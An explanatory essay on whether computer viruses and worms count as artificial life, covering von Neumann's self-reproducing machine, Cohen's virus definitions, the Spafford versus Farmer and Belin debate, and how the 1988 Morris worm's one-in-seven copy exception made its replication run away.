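# Computer viruses and worms as artificial life, and the fear of self-replicating code escaping control

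## Viruses, worms and artificial life: what the words meant

A computer virus is code that copies itself into other programs, or into areas of a disk, and runs when they run. A worm is a self-copying program that runs on its own and moves from machine to machine over a network. Artificial life is the study of man-made systems that behave like living ones. The field took shape from 1987, as viruses were becoming a common nuisance on personal computers, and some of its researchers thought viruses met most of the criteria for life. Other people had the more practical worry that self-copying code might spread where its author never meant it to, and that nobody could then recall it.

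Whether self-replicating code is alive is a separate question from whether it could escape control, though both involve copying and people have often confused them. For example, a chain letter spreads without being alive, and a program could evolve inside a simulation for a very long time without causing anyone trouble.

### How a program can copy itself

In the late 1940s, before anyone had written a computer virus or worm, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build an exact copy of itself. A machine that works from a plan needs a plan of everything it builds. To copy itself along with its plan, it seems to need a plan that contains a plan of itself, which must contain another, and so on without end.

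Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948, describes how a machine could reproduce itself. He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers, and a machine assembled from those parts. Unit A of the machine is a builder that, given a description of any machine, collects parts and assembles that machine. Unit B copies any description, whatever it describes. Unit C is a controller. It starts A, which builds the machine described, then starts B, which copies the description, and finally puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

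Von Neumann called the three units together D. Without a description, D has nothing to build. Given a description of D itself, unit A builds a second D, unit B copies the description, and unit C inserts the copy into the new D, which completes the second machine. The description covers only D and doesn't have to describe itself, because B copies it mechanically, so there is no infinite regress. The machine uses the same description in two ways, as instructions to follow and as something to copy. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, compare the scheme to a Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego, so that the kit can both follow the manual and copy it.

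Von Neumann saw that this resembled heredity, with the description acting roughly as a gene. A random change to the description will usually wreck the offspring, but not always. If it covers D plus some extra device F, a change in the part about F leaves the copying machinery intact, and every later generation inherits the altered F. He acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, since a natural gene probably holds only cues, not a full description of the organism. Taylor and Dorin point out that he set aside crystal growth as a trivial kind of reproduction and wanted machines that would pass mutations to their descendants, so that they could grow more capable over time.

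Von Neumann completed a detailed design for only one version of his self-reproducing machine, on a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states. A single machine with its description needed about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the time could handle. Umberto Pesavento presented the first working implementation, a somewhat simplified one, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995), some forty years after the design.

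Self-replication is much easier for software. A stored program is a row of numbers that the processor can execute as instructions and a program can read as data. Jean-Yves Marion, in ERCIM News, traces this to Alan Turing's universal machine, which runs any program by reading it as data. Von Neumann had to design this double use into his machine, but every computer already provides it. A program reproduces when it writes its own bytes to a place where the computer will later execute them. It needs no builder, because the machine that will run the copy already exists. A self-copying program is therefore simpler than von Neumann's machine, and is more like the description inside that machine than the whole machine.

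The first person to run experiments of this sort on a computer was Nils Aall Barricelli, who worked night shifts on the machine at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study in 1953. Taylor and Dorin describe his world as a strip of squares, each empty or holding a small whole number. In his earliest trials, done by hand on graph paper, a number n copied itself n squares to the left or right. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number went there instead, which served as a mutation. The results disappointed him because the numbers never formed anything more complex, however many mutations occurred. He then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby. Clusters formed that reproduced together, repaired damage and suffered from parasites. The numbers could not spread to another machine, and they multiplied only because Barricelli's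 rules copied them.

### Virus and worm

A biological virus injects its genetic material into a cell, which then makes more viruses. Eugene Spafford's *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994) describes a computer virus as a short segment of machine code, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes, that copies itself into larger "host" programs. When someone runs the host, the viral code usually runs first, copies itself into one or more other programs, and then lets the host continue. Often the only visible sign is that the file has grown a little. Many of the successful viruses on personal computers also stayed in memory after the host had finished, so running one infected program could expose every program the user opened until the next restart. Anything a virus does besides copying, such as showing a message or deleting files, belongs to a separate part called the payload, and some viruses have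 none.

Elk Cloner is a good early example of a computer virus. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Computer virus*, Richard Skrenta wrote it in 1981 as a practical joke, while he was in the ninth grade at a school near Pittsburgh. It attached itself to Apple's disk operating system and spread on floppy disks, so a person had to carry a disk to each new computer. On the fiftieth use, it displayed a short poem.

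The Morris worm, named after its author, shut down much of the internet in November 1988. It ran as a program in its own right and spread from machine to machine across the network without altering the programs it found there. Spafford uses this last trait to distinguish worms from viruses, which change other programs. "Host" therefore means a program when applied to a virus and a machine when applied to a worm.

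Newspapers and some scientists ignored the difference between viruses and worms and called nearly everything a virus. *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990), an essay on the future of man-made organisms, describes the 1988 worm as "a computer virus". The difference matters because a virus of the floppy-disk era depended on people swapping programs, whereas a worm could spread at the speed of the network without human help.

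### Two words from science fiction

Novelists used both words first. *Antedating of "Computer Virus"*, a post to a dialect scholars' mailing list, reports that the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest citation for "virus" in its computing sense is David Gerrold's 1972 novel *When HARLIE Was One*. Steven Bellovin (2003) recalled in a message to fellow network engineers that the program in the novel spread by autodialler, a device that telephones other computers, and that the novel also had a "vaccine" program. By later usage, Gerrold's virus looks more like a worm, and Spafford agrees that it does not fit the accepted definition of a virus.

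Gerrold may not have been first either. Bill Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, found a program named VIRUS in Gregory Benford's story "The Scarred Man", which appeared in May 1970. Benford writes in *Catch Me If You Can*, in Communications of the ACM, that he made a real virus at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in 1969. By his account, it was a few lines of Fortran that attached themselves to programs on their way to a particular terminal, and by the next day they had turned up in a lot of unrelated code. The claim rests on his own recollection, published about forty years later.

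John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) has "tapeworms" that carry information through networks, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates the computing sense of "worm" to that year. The dictionary defines a worm as a program that duplicates itself "without becoming incorporated into another program". John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox, took the name from Brunner for the experimental network programs they described in 1982.

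By then, real self-copying programs had existed for a decade. Scientific American's *Electronic Pathogens* dates one of them, Creeper, to the early 1970s. It moved around the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and printed a taunt on the screen but did nothing worse. Nobody called it a virus at the time. Users wrote a second program, Reaper, to erase it.

### Cohen's definition and its reach

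The name "virus" stuck because of a class demonstration. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984) that he thought of a self-spreading program on 3 November 1983, as an experiment for a weekly security seminar. His supervisor, Len Adleman, suggested calling it a virus. Adleman later told WeLiveSecurity that neither of them knew of any earlier experiments (*Professor Len Adleman explains computer virus term*, 2017).

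Cohen wrote the virus in eight hours on a shared Unix computer and showed it to the seminar on 10 November. He hid it at the start of a new utility that drew diagrams of the file system, and advertised the utility to other users on the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials he gained every privilege on the machine in under an hour; the average was under thirty minutes and the fastest was under five. As precautions, he triggered each infection by hand, recorded where the virus spread, stored the code in encrypted pieces and cleaned the files afterwards. After hearing the results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on their system.

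*Computer Viruses*, the printed version of the paper that followed (Cohen, 1987), defines a virus in the wording most people still use, as a program that can infect others "by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself". If user A's program carries the virus and user B runs it, B's programs can become infected, then the programs of anyone who shares with B, and so on along the chain of sharing. The definition does not require a virus to do harm. Cohen, who later argued for useful viruses, gave the example of one that asks permission and then compresses programs to save disk space. He also distinguished worms from viruses because worms do not infect anything.

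Cohen's formal definition is different because he needed a mathematical model of a computer to prove theorems, among them that no program can detect every virus. He used the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Vesselin Bontchev explains in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that a Turing machine has only one program, the contents of its tape, so there are no "other programs" for a virus to modify. Cohen therefore defined a virus through the history of the tape. Roughly, a sequence of symbols is a virus for a particular machine if the machine interprets it and the sequence, or an evolved form of it, later appears elsewhere on the tape. The same symbols might do nothing on another machine.

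Cohen's formal definition of a virus does not mention other programs, so a virus no longer needs a host and can be anything whose execution can produce a copy of it. This includes a great deal of legitimate software. Bontchev's examples are a compiler (the tool that translates a programmer's text into runnable code) when it compiles its own source, a file manager when a user copies it with itself, and the DISKCOPY command when it is on the system diskette it duplicates. Spafford adds text editors and network file-transfer programs. The formal definition also includes worms, which Cohen's informal definition excludes.

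A definition this broad suits a mathematician, who wants a clean object to prove things about, but it does not help someone writing antivirus software, which should not flag a compiler as a threat. It also caused a long misunderstanding, because Cohen was using the broad sense of the word when he spoke of good viruses, while his critics thought he meant the narrow one.

Later theorists tried to make the definition more precise but did not settle it. According to *Computer Viruses: The Abstract Theory Revisited* (2019), Adleman's 1990 definition treats a virus as a mapping from programs to infected programs, so a virus once more needs a host. A group writing in 2006 found that too restrictive and again allowed viruses without a host. *Metamorphism* (2026), a mathematical study of viruses that rewrite their own code, still starts from Cohen's Turing machines. Practitioners mostly did not adopt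 these formal definitions. Bontchev prefers a rule of thumb that a virus alters programs or their surroundings so that anyone who calls an infected program also calls a copy of the virus. This includes viruses that sit in a disk's start-up area and never touch a program file, which Cohen's one-sentence definition seems to leave out.

Brain, which appeared in January 1986 and spread by floppy disk, was the first significant virus for MS-DOS, the operating system of the IBM personal computer. Seven years later Spafford counted several thousand viruses, most of them for the same system. He blamed the design of the machines. Their makers had built them for a single trusted user, with almost no protection, and then people began to swap disks and join networks. Mainframes had stricter controls, and the only viruses reported on them were researchers' experiments.

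### Core War and artificial life

In the game Core War, players write programs that compete for control of the memory, or "core", of a simulated computer. A May 1984 article in Scientific American traced the idea to an older game among employees of Bell Labs. Self-copying is a good way to win. According to Farmer and Belin, a successful program fills the memory with its own pattern until little of its opponent's remains.

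Steen Rasmussen and colleagues turned the game into an experiment named VENUS. They let the programs mutate and gave each memory location a steady supply of "resources". A program could run only where there were enough resources, which the experimenters could make plentiful or scarce. When resources were plentiful and the memory started with partly random contents, simple organisms that copied and split appeared without anyone having written them. They could not escape into the real operating system because they ran only inside the simulation. Farmer and Belin wrote that all responsible researchers in the field contained their programs this way.

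Christopher Langton defined artificial life as the study of man-made systems that behave in ways characteristic of living ones. Part of the motive was dissatisfaction with biology, which has only one example of life to study. Everything alive on Earth shares the same basic chemistry, so it is hard to know which features of life are necessary and which are accidents of its history here. Organisms in a computer offered a second example. Researchers could also know everything about them and change them or their world at will, which Farmer and Belin compared to the advantage physicists, who can experiment, have over astronomers, who can only observe.

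Most artificial organisms existed only in laboratories, in environments built for them. Computer viruses were already spreading on machines that people had bought for other purposes. Farmer and Belin expected readers to find it hard to see how a program could be alive, so they used the virus as their first example.

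## Whether a computer virus meets the criteria for life

Farmer and Belin needed a definition of life to decide whether a computer virus is alive, but they could not find one that worked. Each property they tried, taken alone, either included things that are clearly not alive or excluded things that clearly are. Reproduction, for example, excludes mules. They settled for a list of eight properties they associated with life, which they admitted was "far from adequate". They also treated life as a matter of degree, because biological viruses seemed to them to lie about midway between living and nonliving things.

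Spafford discussed the question in *Computer Viruses – A Form of Artificial Life?*, a paper for an artificial life workshop in Santa Fe in February 1990, and again in his 1994 article, where he used Farmer and Belin's list and added growth. Farmer and Belin had deliberately left growth out because mountains, crystals, rust and garbage dumps all grow, and many adult organisms do not. They thought that viruses had most of the properties of life without being fully alive, while Spafford thought that viruses were not alive.

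| Does a computer virus have this property? | Farmer and Belin | Spafford |
|---|---|---|
| It is a pattern in space and time, not a particular piece of matter | Yes | Nearly |
| It reproduces | Yes | Apparently, but the computer does the copying |
| It stores a description of itself | Yes | Yes |
| It has a metabolism | Yes, the computer's | No |
| It interacts with its surroundings | Yes | Yes |
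| Its parts depend on one another | Yes | Yes, but someone can reassemble them |
| It is stable under small disturbances | Only in part | Yes |
| It can evolve | Only through programmers | No |
| It grows | Not on their list | Yes |

### Pattern, parts and stability

Farmer and Belin called life a pattern because a human body replaces most of its cells many times over yet remains the same organism. A computer virus is also a pattern, made of magnetised spots on a disk or electrical states in memory. Spafford wondered whether such a pattern exists in space. He thought a printout of the code would not be the virus, just as a photograph of a person is not the person.

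Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, raised a harder objection to computer organisms in general. A program in the abstract, the thing its author can copyright, never changes, although individual copies do. Organisms develop, metabolise and die, so an abstract pattern cannot be an organism, just as the elephant species is not an elephant. Olson concluded that a living thing in a computer would have to be a physical object, made of the metal and silicon the program was running on. When the program stopped, the organism would die and leave "a wiry corpse". He found this bold but not obviously absurd.

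Farmer and Belin can accept most of this. They described life as a pattern in spacetime, which fits a copy of the Brain virus on a particular floppy disk but not Brain in general. Olson's account narrows the claim, however. On his view only a running copy could be alive, because an infected disk in a drawer does nothing.

The criterion that a virus most easily meets is storing a description of itself. Its code corresponds to the description in von Neumann's machine, and Spafford compared it to DNA. A virus also clearly interacts with its surroundings, since it examines the computer's memory and disks and changes system settings so that it will run again. Spafford blamed most of the damage viruses cause on these interactions, which often go wrong because of bugs or a configuration the virus's author did not foresee.

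Farmer and Belin used "interdependence" to mean that an organism, unlike a rock, often dies if someone breaks it in two. Erasing an instruction or two will also disable most viruses. Spafford agreed but pointed out that a virus, unlike an animal, will run again if someone later puts its pieces back together. To him this made viruses more like simple machines or chemical reactions. This objection is not strong, because some organisms also survive an interruption. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, considers spores that have stayed frozen for centuries. Even if all activity in them had stopped, she argues, nobody would call a spore dead while it could still start up again. Her example does not cover reassembly from pieces, but the ability to stop and restart does not rule out life.

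The two sides disagreed about whether viruses are stable because they considered different disturbances. Spafford considered changes in the virus's surroundings. Many viruses coped with disk errors, full disks and different makes of computer better than most commercial software did. Farmer and Belin also considered changes to the virus itself, and concluded that a random change to the code almost always breaks it. This second kind of stability matters more for the argument, because a program that breaks so easily is unlikely to improve through random changes.

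Growth adds little to the case that computer viruses are alive. Spafford's evidence of growth was that the number of infected systems had roughly doubled each year, but this describes a growing population, since a single copy of a virus does not get bigger.

### What does the copying

Spafford accepted that viruses reproduce but questioned whether they reproduce themselves. Code on a disk is inert, and the computer reads it, executes it and writes the copy. If a virus reproduces itself in this way, he argued, then so do the blueprints for a Xerox machine, since someone could build the machine from them and use it to copy them.

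Comparing a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier is accurate about the machinery, because a virus, in von Neumann's terms, has the description but neither the builder nor the copier. The comparison is less accurate about the instructions. The blueprints explain how to build a photocopier, but someone else has to think of copying them on it. A virus contains instructions for copying itself, and a computer that runs it will follow them even though its owner never intended it.

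In *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances* (2007), Webster and Malcolm formalized this question. They borrowed the word "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for an opportunity to act that the environment offers an animal, such as the shelter a cave affords. They call anything that gets copied a reproducer, and they classify it by what it affords itself and what something else has to afford it. Reproduction needs a description of the reproducer and a mechanism that makes a copy from the description. Each may come from the reproducer itself or from outside it, which gives four types.

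| | Its own copying mechanism | Mechanism at least partly from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Its own description | Type I: von Neumann's machine | Type II: T4, a virus that infects bacteria |
| Description at least partly from outside | Type III: a compiler given its own source text | Type IV: a page on a photocopier |

The types are defined in terms of actions. A model of reproduction lists the entities present, the possible states of the system and the actions that lead from one state to the next. Aff(e, r) is the set of actions that entity e affords to the reproducer r, meaning that r can perform them only when e is present. The set sd contains the actions by which r obtains its description, and rm contains the actions that build the copy. If all the actions in both sets belong to Aff(r, r), so that r needs nothing but itself, then r is Type I. If some actions in rm depend on another entity,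 r is Type II, and so on. The scheme also allows for degrees of reliance on other entities. Bacteriophage T4 injects its genetic material into the bacterium without help, so it relies on its host less than a damaged T4 that could not do so.

Webster and Malcolm then classified a simple computer virus, written in a language invented for modelling, using two models. In the first, the only entity besides the virus was the file store. They treated the operating system, the software that runs the computer and manages its files, as part of the laws of nature, just as thermodynamics does not count as help given to a bacterium. The virus needed the file store to find its own code but made the copy itself, so it was Type III, like the compiler. In the second model, they counted the operating system as an outside agent. The virus then needed help with both steps, so it was Type IV, like the photocopied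 page.

Both models described the same virus and differed only in what they counted as the virus's helpers and what they counted as its environment. Webster and Malcolm acknowledged that it seems inconsistent to put a virus in the same class as a photocopy, and attributed the result to the choice of model. Spafford's objection depends on the same choice. When he says that the computer does the copying, he counts the computer as an agent, while Farmer and Belin treated it as the environment the virus lives in. Both views are consistent with how viruses work.

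They also conjectured that anything outside Type I must combine with something else to reproduce, and that the combination is Type I. T4 and its host bacterium, for example, together have both a description and the machinery to use it. An infected computer would be another such combination. Webster (2008) developed the scheme further in *Formal Models of Reproduction* and proved theorems about assisted and unassisted reproduction.

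### Whose energy counts

A metabolism converts matter and energy from the environment into the pattern and activities of an organism. Farmer and Belin wrote that a virus uses the metabolism of its host computer and directs electrical energy towards preserving and copying itself. Spafford replied that a virus has no metabolism, because the computer uses the energy and would use the same amount running a game or, in most cases, sitting idle.

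Ackley (2000) rejected this reasoning in *Real artificial life*, though he did not name Spafford. He wrote that it does not matter if the processor gives off the same heat whatever it runs, because the energy consumed while a program is running is consumed "at the behest of that program". Spafford's argument also depends on the hardware of his time. A modern laptop draws less power when idle, so a virus running on one does increase consumption. By Spafford's reasoning, improved power management would therefore have given viruses a metabolism, which seems odd.

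Part of Spafford's objection still holds, because using energy is not the same as having a metabolism. Boden distinguishes three meanings of metabolism. In the weakest, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist. Supporters of life in computers point out that their organisms meet this standard, since they vanish when the power is cut off. In a stronger sense, a creature must collect and use up its own supply of energy. Boden's example is two small robots, built by Grey Walter around 1950, that moved about the floor and recharged their own batteries. In the full biological sense, an organism uses energy and matter to build and maintain its own body, and stores some of the energy for later. By this standard, a program that runs on mains power has no metabolism, even if it has a simulated energy budget.

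A computer virus passes only the weakest of these tests. It has no energy supply of its own, and the computer maintains the memory that holds it. This would not disqualify it under Farmer and Belin's criteria, because they state that some organisms, including biological viruses, use the metabolism of others.

The physicist Stephen Hawking went further than they did and told a computer trade show in Boston that computer viruses should count as life. Watts (1994) reported the remark for The Independent in *Hawking says computer virus is form of life*. In *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) defined life as an orderly system that can resist the general drift into disorder and reproduce itself. Such a system usually has a set of instructions and a mechanism to carry them out, which in biology are genes and metabolism. A computer virus has only the instructions and reprograms the metabolism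 of its host, so he called it "a rather degenerate form" of life, like a biological virus.

Hawking answered the objection that viruses are parasites and cannot exist without their hosts by saying that most forms of life, including humans, are parasites in the sense that they feed on other forms of life. But this overlooks that a person who eats a carrot digests it and makes new cells with their own body, whereas a virus relies on its host to copy it.

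### Would biological viruses pass?

Responding to Hawking, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins agreed that computer viruses are about as alive as ordinary viruses, but told Watts "that's not very alive". He said that a living thing should have some independence and that both kinds of virus lack it.

Dawkins's reply suggests a test for Spafford's objections. An objection that also excludes the influenza virus can show only that both kinds of virus lack something cells have, not that computer viruses are less alive than biological ones.

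The copying objection also excludes biological viruses. T4's genetic material is a set of instructions that the bacterium uses to make new viruses. Koonin and Krupovic (2026), in *Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?*, describe the same dependence in all viruses, which replicate only inside host cells and rely on them for energy and for making proteins. Giant viruses, which biologists have been finding since 2003, come closest to being exceptions. Some have more genetic material than many bacteria, and one carries nearly all the components for making proteins except the ribosome, the structure that assembles them. According to *20 years of research on giant viruses*, none of the recently discovered viruses has the genes to make a working ribosome, so they still depend on their hosts' machinery.

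The energy objection also excludes biological viruses, because the cell uses the energy. Koonin and Krupovic cite a report that might complicate this, which found that particles of the giant pandoraviruses can generate a proton gradient, a difference in charge and acidity that cells use to store energy. They do not think that this or any similar discovery would make a virus something like a cell.

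Koonin and Krupovic's reason also weakens Spafford's point about reassembly. They divide everything that evolves into reproducers and replicators. (Their "reproducer" is narrower than Webster and Malcolm's.) Cells are reproducers because each one comes physically from an earlier cell, in an unbroken line going back to the last common ancestor of all cells. Viruses are replicators, which they compare to digital devices. Only the information in the genetic sequence has to pass from one generation to the next, not the particle that carried it. So if a reassembled computer virus lacks physical continuity, so does every new generation of a biological virus.

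Two of Spafford's objections do separate computer viruses from biological ones. The first concerns evolution. Giant viruses evolved from smaller ones several times, mainly by picking up genes from their hosts, and nobody designed the change. The second concerns the surroundings. Spafford doubted that life could exist "in an otherwise barren and empty ecosystem", and thought that calling a computer virus alive implies that some part of the computer is alive too. A biological virus always has a living host, but a computer virus has one only if part of the computer is alive. Ackley was willing to accept that implication, and asked whether anyone really wanted to deny that the growing world of networked computers was artificial life. Even if no part of the computer is alive, the objection has a weakness, because the earliest life on Earth must have begun where nothing else was alive, although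 it cannot have been parasitic.

Anyone who accepts the copying and energy objections should therefore say that biological viruses are not alive either. Some biologists do, and *A Place for Viruses on the Tree of Life* mentions a 2009 article that gives this as the first of ten reasons to leave viruses off the tree of life. *What is life?* lists what viruses cannot do, including metabolise and reproduce by themselves, but still describes their status as controversial. It quotes an older textbook by K. Smith, which says the question of whether viruses are living organisms "must be left to the questioner himself to answer".

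### Self-replication and open-ended evolution

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, avoided most of these arguments by using only two criteria. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, in which the experimenter does not set fitness and new kinds of organism keep appearing. He offered this as his own conception of life and did not expect general agreement.

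Ray's definition of life does not require metabolism. He treated processor time as the counterpart of energy and memory as the counterpart of space, and a program only had to compete for both. The copying objection doesn't apply to his definition either, since his own organisms were programs that a computer executed. A computer virus fails his definition only because it does not evolve. He wrote that viruses and worms are capable of replication, "but fortunately, not evolution".

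Most computer simulations of evolution failed Ray's definition in the opposite way, because their organisms evolved but did not replicate themselves. Each organism was a data structure with a fixed set of genes, and the simulator copied the ones that scored best by rules the programmer had written. Ray thought self-replication was essential because creatures that copy themselves can find ways to succeed, including exploiting one another, that no experimenter would think of.

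These authors all agreed that the viruses of their day did not evolve by themselves. Spafford knew of viruses with more than a dozen variants, but programmers had written the variants, often to get past antivirus software. He also described behaviour that programmers had written but that looks like the result of natural selection. The DenZuk virus seeks out and overwrites copies of Brain, and other viruses mark the systems they infect to avoid infecting them again. The nearest thing to an exception was two strains of a Macintosh virus that sometimes combined into forms unlike either parent, but these forms usually could not reproduce. This leaves open whether programmers and antivirus companies together amount to a kind of natural selection.

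Spafford and Ray disagreed about why viruses fail to evolve. Spafford thought that one could conceivably write a virus that evolved, but that it would be many orders of magnitude larger than most host programs and too large to spread widely. He gave no calculation. Ray blamed the languages of ordinary computers, in which almost no possible sequences of instructions do anything useful, so nearly every mutation breaks the program. He designed Tierra, a computer simulated in software, with a language in which mutations were less likely to do so. The organism he started it with had only 80 instructions, and its descendants diversified, some becoming parasites. This counts against Spafford's argument from size, since a very short program can evolve if its language tolerates mutations, but it does not show that a virus on an ordinary computer could do the same.

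Boden raised several difficulties with making evolution a requirement for life. If the ability to evolve defines life, then the basic living thing is a population over many generations, and a single lion or oak tree is not a clear example. A species that stopped evolving would no longer count as living. An engineered organism might also copy itself perfectly and so never vary, and it would be strange to call it lifeless for that reason. Boden still included evolution on her list for the time being because it explains so much in biology. Farmer and Belin partly avoided the difficulty about individuals by describing evolution as a property of a lineage rather than an organism.

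### What depends on the answer

The disagreement about whether computer viruses are alive is mostly about how to define life. Farmer, Belin and Spafford agreed that a virus needs outside machinery to copy itself, and that people make nearly all the improvements to it. Spafford conceded that the definition of life could be adjusted to include or exclude viruses, and he thought them a useful test case for such definitions. Olson even listed Spafford, along with Farmer and Belin, among those who had given at least guarded support to the idea of life in a computer.

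A computer virus does the same harm whether or not it counts as alive. Ackley's example is Melissa, which was reported on more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks in 1999. It carried no payload, but it clogged networks and disabled servers around the world. Ackley noted that, unlike a simulated hurricane, which gets nobody wet, a virus is as real as the files it infects. Spafford thought releasing viruses was unethical because they run without consent and nobody can recall them, and neither objection depends on whether they are alive.

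Some of the properties on the list, such as reliance on outside help, have practical consequences whether or not a virus counts as alive. Webster and Malcolm point out that the less a virus needs from the operating system, the fewer of its actions an antivirus program can observe while the virus runs. Their two models correspond to two kinds of monitor. One watches only the disk, while the other also watches requests to the operating system and so has more chances to detect the virus.

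Evolution is another criterion for life. As long as only programmers change a virus, someone can capture a copy and work out what all the identical copies will do. Ray warned that code that evolved on real machines could be hard to eradicate because its instructions would keep changing, which was one of his reasons for keeping his organisms inside a simulated computer. But a program can escape control without evolving. The Morris worm ran only the instructions its author had given it, and it still copied itself far more often than he had planned.

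## How the Morris worm's replication ran away

Several years before the Morris worm, a worm ran out of control at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a local network and many stood idle at night. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe how they used the idle machines to run a worm, a single computation spread over several machines, each running one part, or segment. To grow, a segment queried one machine after another until an idle one answered, then sent that machine a request to restart and load a copy of the segment over the network. The segments exchanged regular status reports. When one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and found a replacement.

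The design depended on cooperation. A segment could not take over a machine that was running something else, and Shoch and Hupp left out the software for writing to disks so that users could safely leave a disk in the drive. *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) had already called the project an experiment in computations that span many machines.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to test its control mechanism. By morning dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy had become corrupted in transit between machines, so that it failed whenever it started. The worm therefore never reached its full size, and its surviving segments kept trying new machines. Nobody could tell which machines still held a working segment, and some machines were in locked rooms.

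Shoch and Hupp had prepared for something like this because of an "ill-formed but very real concern". They had built an emergency stop into the worm, so that a separate program could halt every segment by sending a special packet over the network. The stop worked, but it left 100 dead machines around the building. They later wrote a "worm watcher" program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past set limits.

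A worm could also grow too large without any corruption. If someone disconnected the middle of the network, each segment of a two-segment worm would treat the other as lost and start a replacement. When the connection came back, there were two worms. Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully, and after the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

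### How the worm of 1988 arrived

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It could spread without anyone's cooperation. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991; first presented in 1989) lists the weaknesses the worm exploited in Berkeley Unix, the operating system of many university machines. Sendmail, the standard mail program, had a debugging option that many suppliers and administrators left switched on. Finger, a service that gives out information about users, did not check the length of the requests it received. Many users had easily guessed passwords. For convenience, machines also kept lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password.

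Once a copy of the worm had found a way into a machine, it sent over a starter program of 99 lines. The target machine compiled and ran the starter, which fetched two versions of the main program, one for Sun 3 computers and one for VAXes. The main program loaded itself into memory, deleted its files from the disk and took the name of an ordinary Unix command interpreter, which made it hard to spot in a list of running programs. Then it looked for more machines to infect.

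*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) cites mail logs in which the worm starts on a Cornell machine just before 5:02 pm and reaches a second one by 5:04, though some people at the time believed it had started at MIT. Before midnight it had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the University of Maryland. Pascal Chesnais of the MIT Media Lab was among the first at MIT to notice it. He thought it was a runaway local program, and his group stopped the strange processes and went out for dinner and ice cream.

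### The check and the one-in-seven exception

Morris had written a routine to limit the number of copies on each machine. According to Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*, a new copy first tried to infect another machine, and only then looked for an older copy on its own machine, where one copy normally listened for newcomers. If the newcomer made contact, the two exchanged random numbers that served as a coin toss, and the loser marked itself to quit. An arrival that went through this check should therefore have left the number of copies unchanged.

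According to Spafford, and to Eichin and Rochlis, a new copy of the worm was already running when it reached the check for other copies on the machine, and one new copy in seven skipped that check, whether or not there were any. Copies that skipped it never took part in the coin toss that decided which of two copies would quit, and Spafford and Seeley both call them immortal. Retellings often say instead that the worm checked whether a machine was already infected and, if it was, copied itself anyway one time in seven.

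Nobody has established why Morris made the exception. Spafford suggested that it protected the worm from administrators, who might otherwise have set up a fake copy to make the real ones quit. Seeley similarly guessed that it guarded against a listener that had stopped responding.

The check also failed in ways that Morris probably did not plan. Before stopping, a copy that lost a coin toss gathered names of machines and users, tried the obvious passwords and worked through at least ten words from its internal list, and it kept attacking other machines in the meantime. Eichin and Rochlis also found several timing errors. If several copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other, each found no listener and tried to become one. One succeeded, and the rest kept running, undetectable by later checks. If a slow machine did not answer within the newcomer's time limit,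 the newcomer also stayed.

This last fault made itself worse, because extra copies slowed the machine and a slower machine failed more checks. Orman (2003) concludes in *The Morris Worm* that the worm became less able to limit itself as infections increased. Each copy kept a list of the machines it had infected and avoided them for twelve hours. But a new copy started with an empty list, so it would soon attack the machine it had come from.

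### Why one in seven was too many

The exception makes copies pile up even if everything else works perfectly. Suppose that the worm has infected every machine it can reach, so new copies can only land on machines that already have one. Suppose also that each copy causes seven arrivals an hour, and that the losers of coin tosses quit immediately. On average, six of the seven arrivals leave the total unchanged and the seventh adds an immortal copy, so each existing copy adds one such copy an hour.

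New copies start copying straight away, so growth compounds continuously. The growth rate r is the number of arrivals per copy per hour multiplied by the fraction that add to the total, here 7 × 1/7 = 1 per hour. After t hours, N copies become N × e^(rt), so the total doubles every ln 2 / r hours, which is about 0.69 hours, or 42 minutes. If new copies waited until the end of the hour to start copying, the total would double only once an hour. An average of one copy per machine becomes about 7 after two hours and about 150 after five.

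Without any check, r would be 7 and the total would double every six minutes. The rule makes the doubling time seven times longer but does not stop the growth. Even with a rarer exception, such as one immortal copy in seventy arrivals, the total would double about every seven hours. The rule lacks any way to end the copies that skip it. If each lasting copy had quit after an hour on average, departures would have balanced arrivals in this example and the total would have stayed level.

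The rate of seven arrivals an hour is an assumption, but not an excessive one. According to Eichin and Rochlis, a copy ran its main cycle about every three minutes and ended each round of attacks after the first success. The calculation leaves out the faults in the check, which added copies, and the limits of real machines, which eventually became too slow to do anything.

Seeley, who worked at the University of Utah, recorded what happened to his department's main computer. Its load average, the number of jobs waiting to run averaged over a minute, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening.

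| Minutes after infection | State of the Utah machine |
|---|---|
| 32 | Load average 5, with noticeably slower responses |
| 52 | Load average 7 |
| 72 | Load average 16 |
| 77 | 100 processes, the maximum; the machine is unusable |
| 91 | An administrator, Jeff Forys, kills the worms |
| 112 | Reinfection has pushed the load average to 27 |
| 120 | Forys shuts the machine down |
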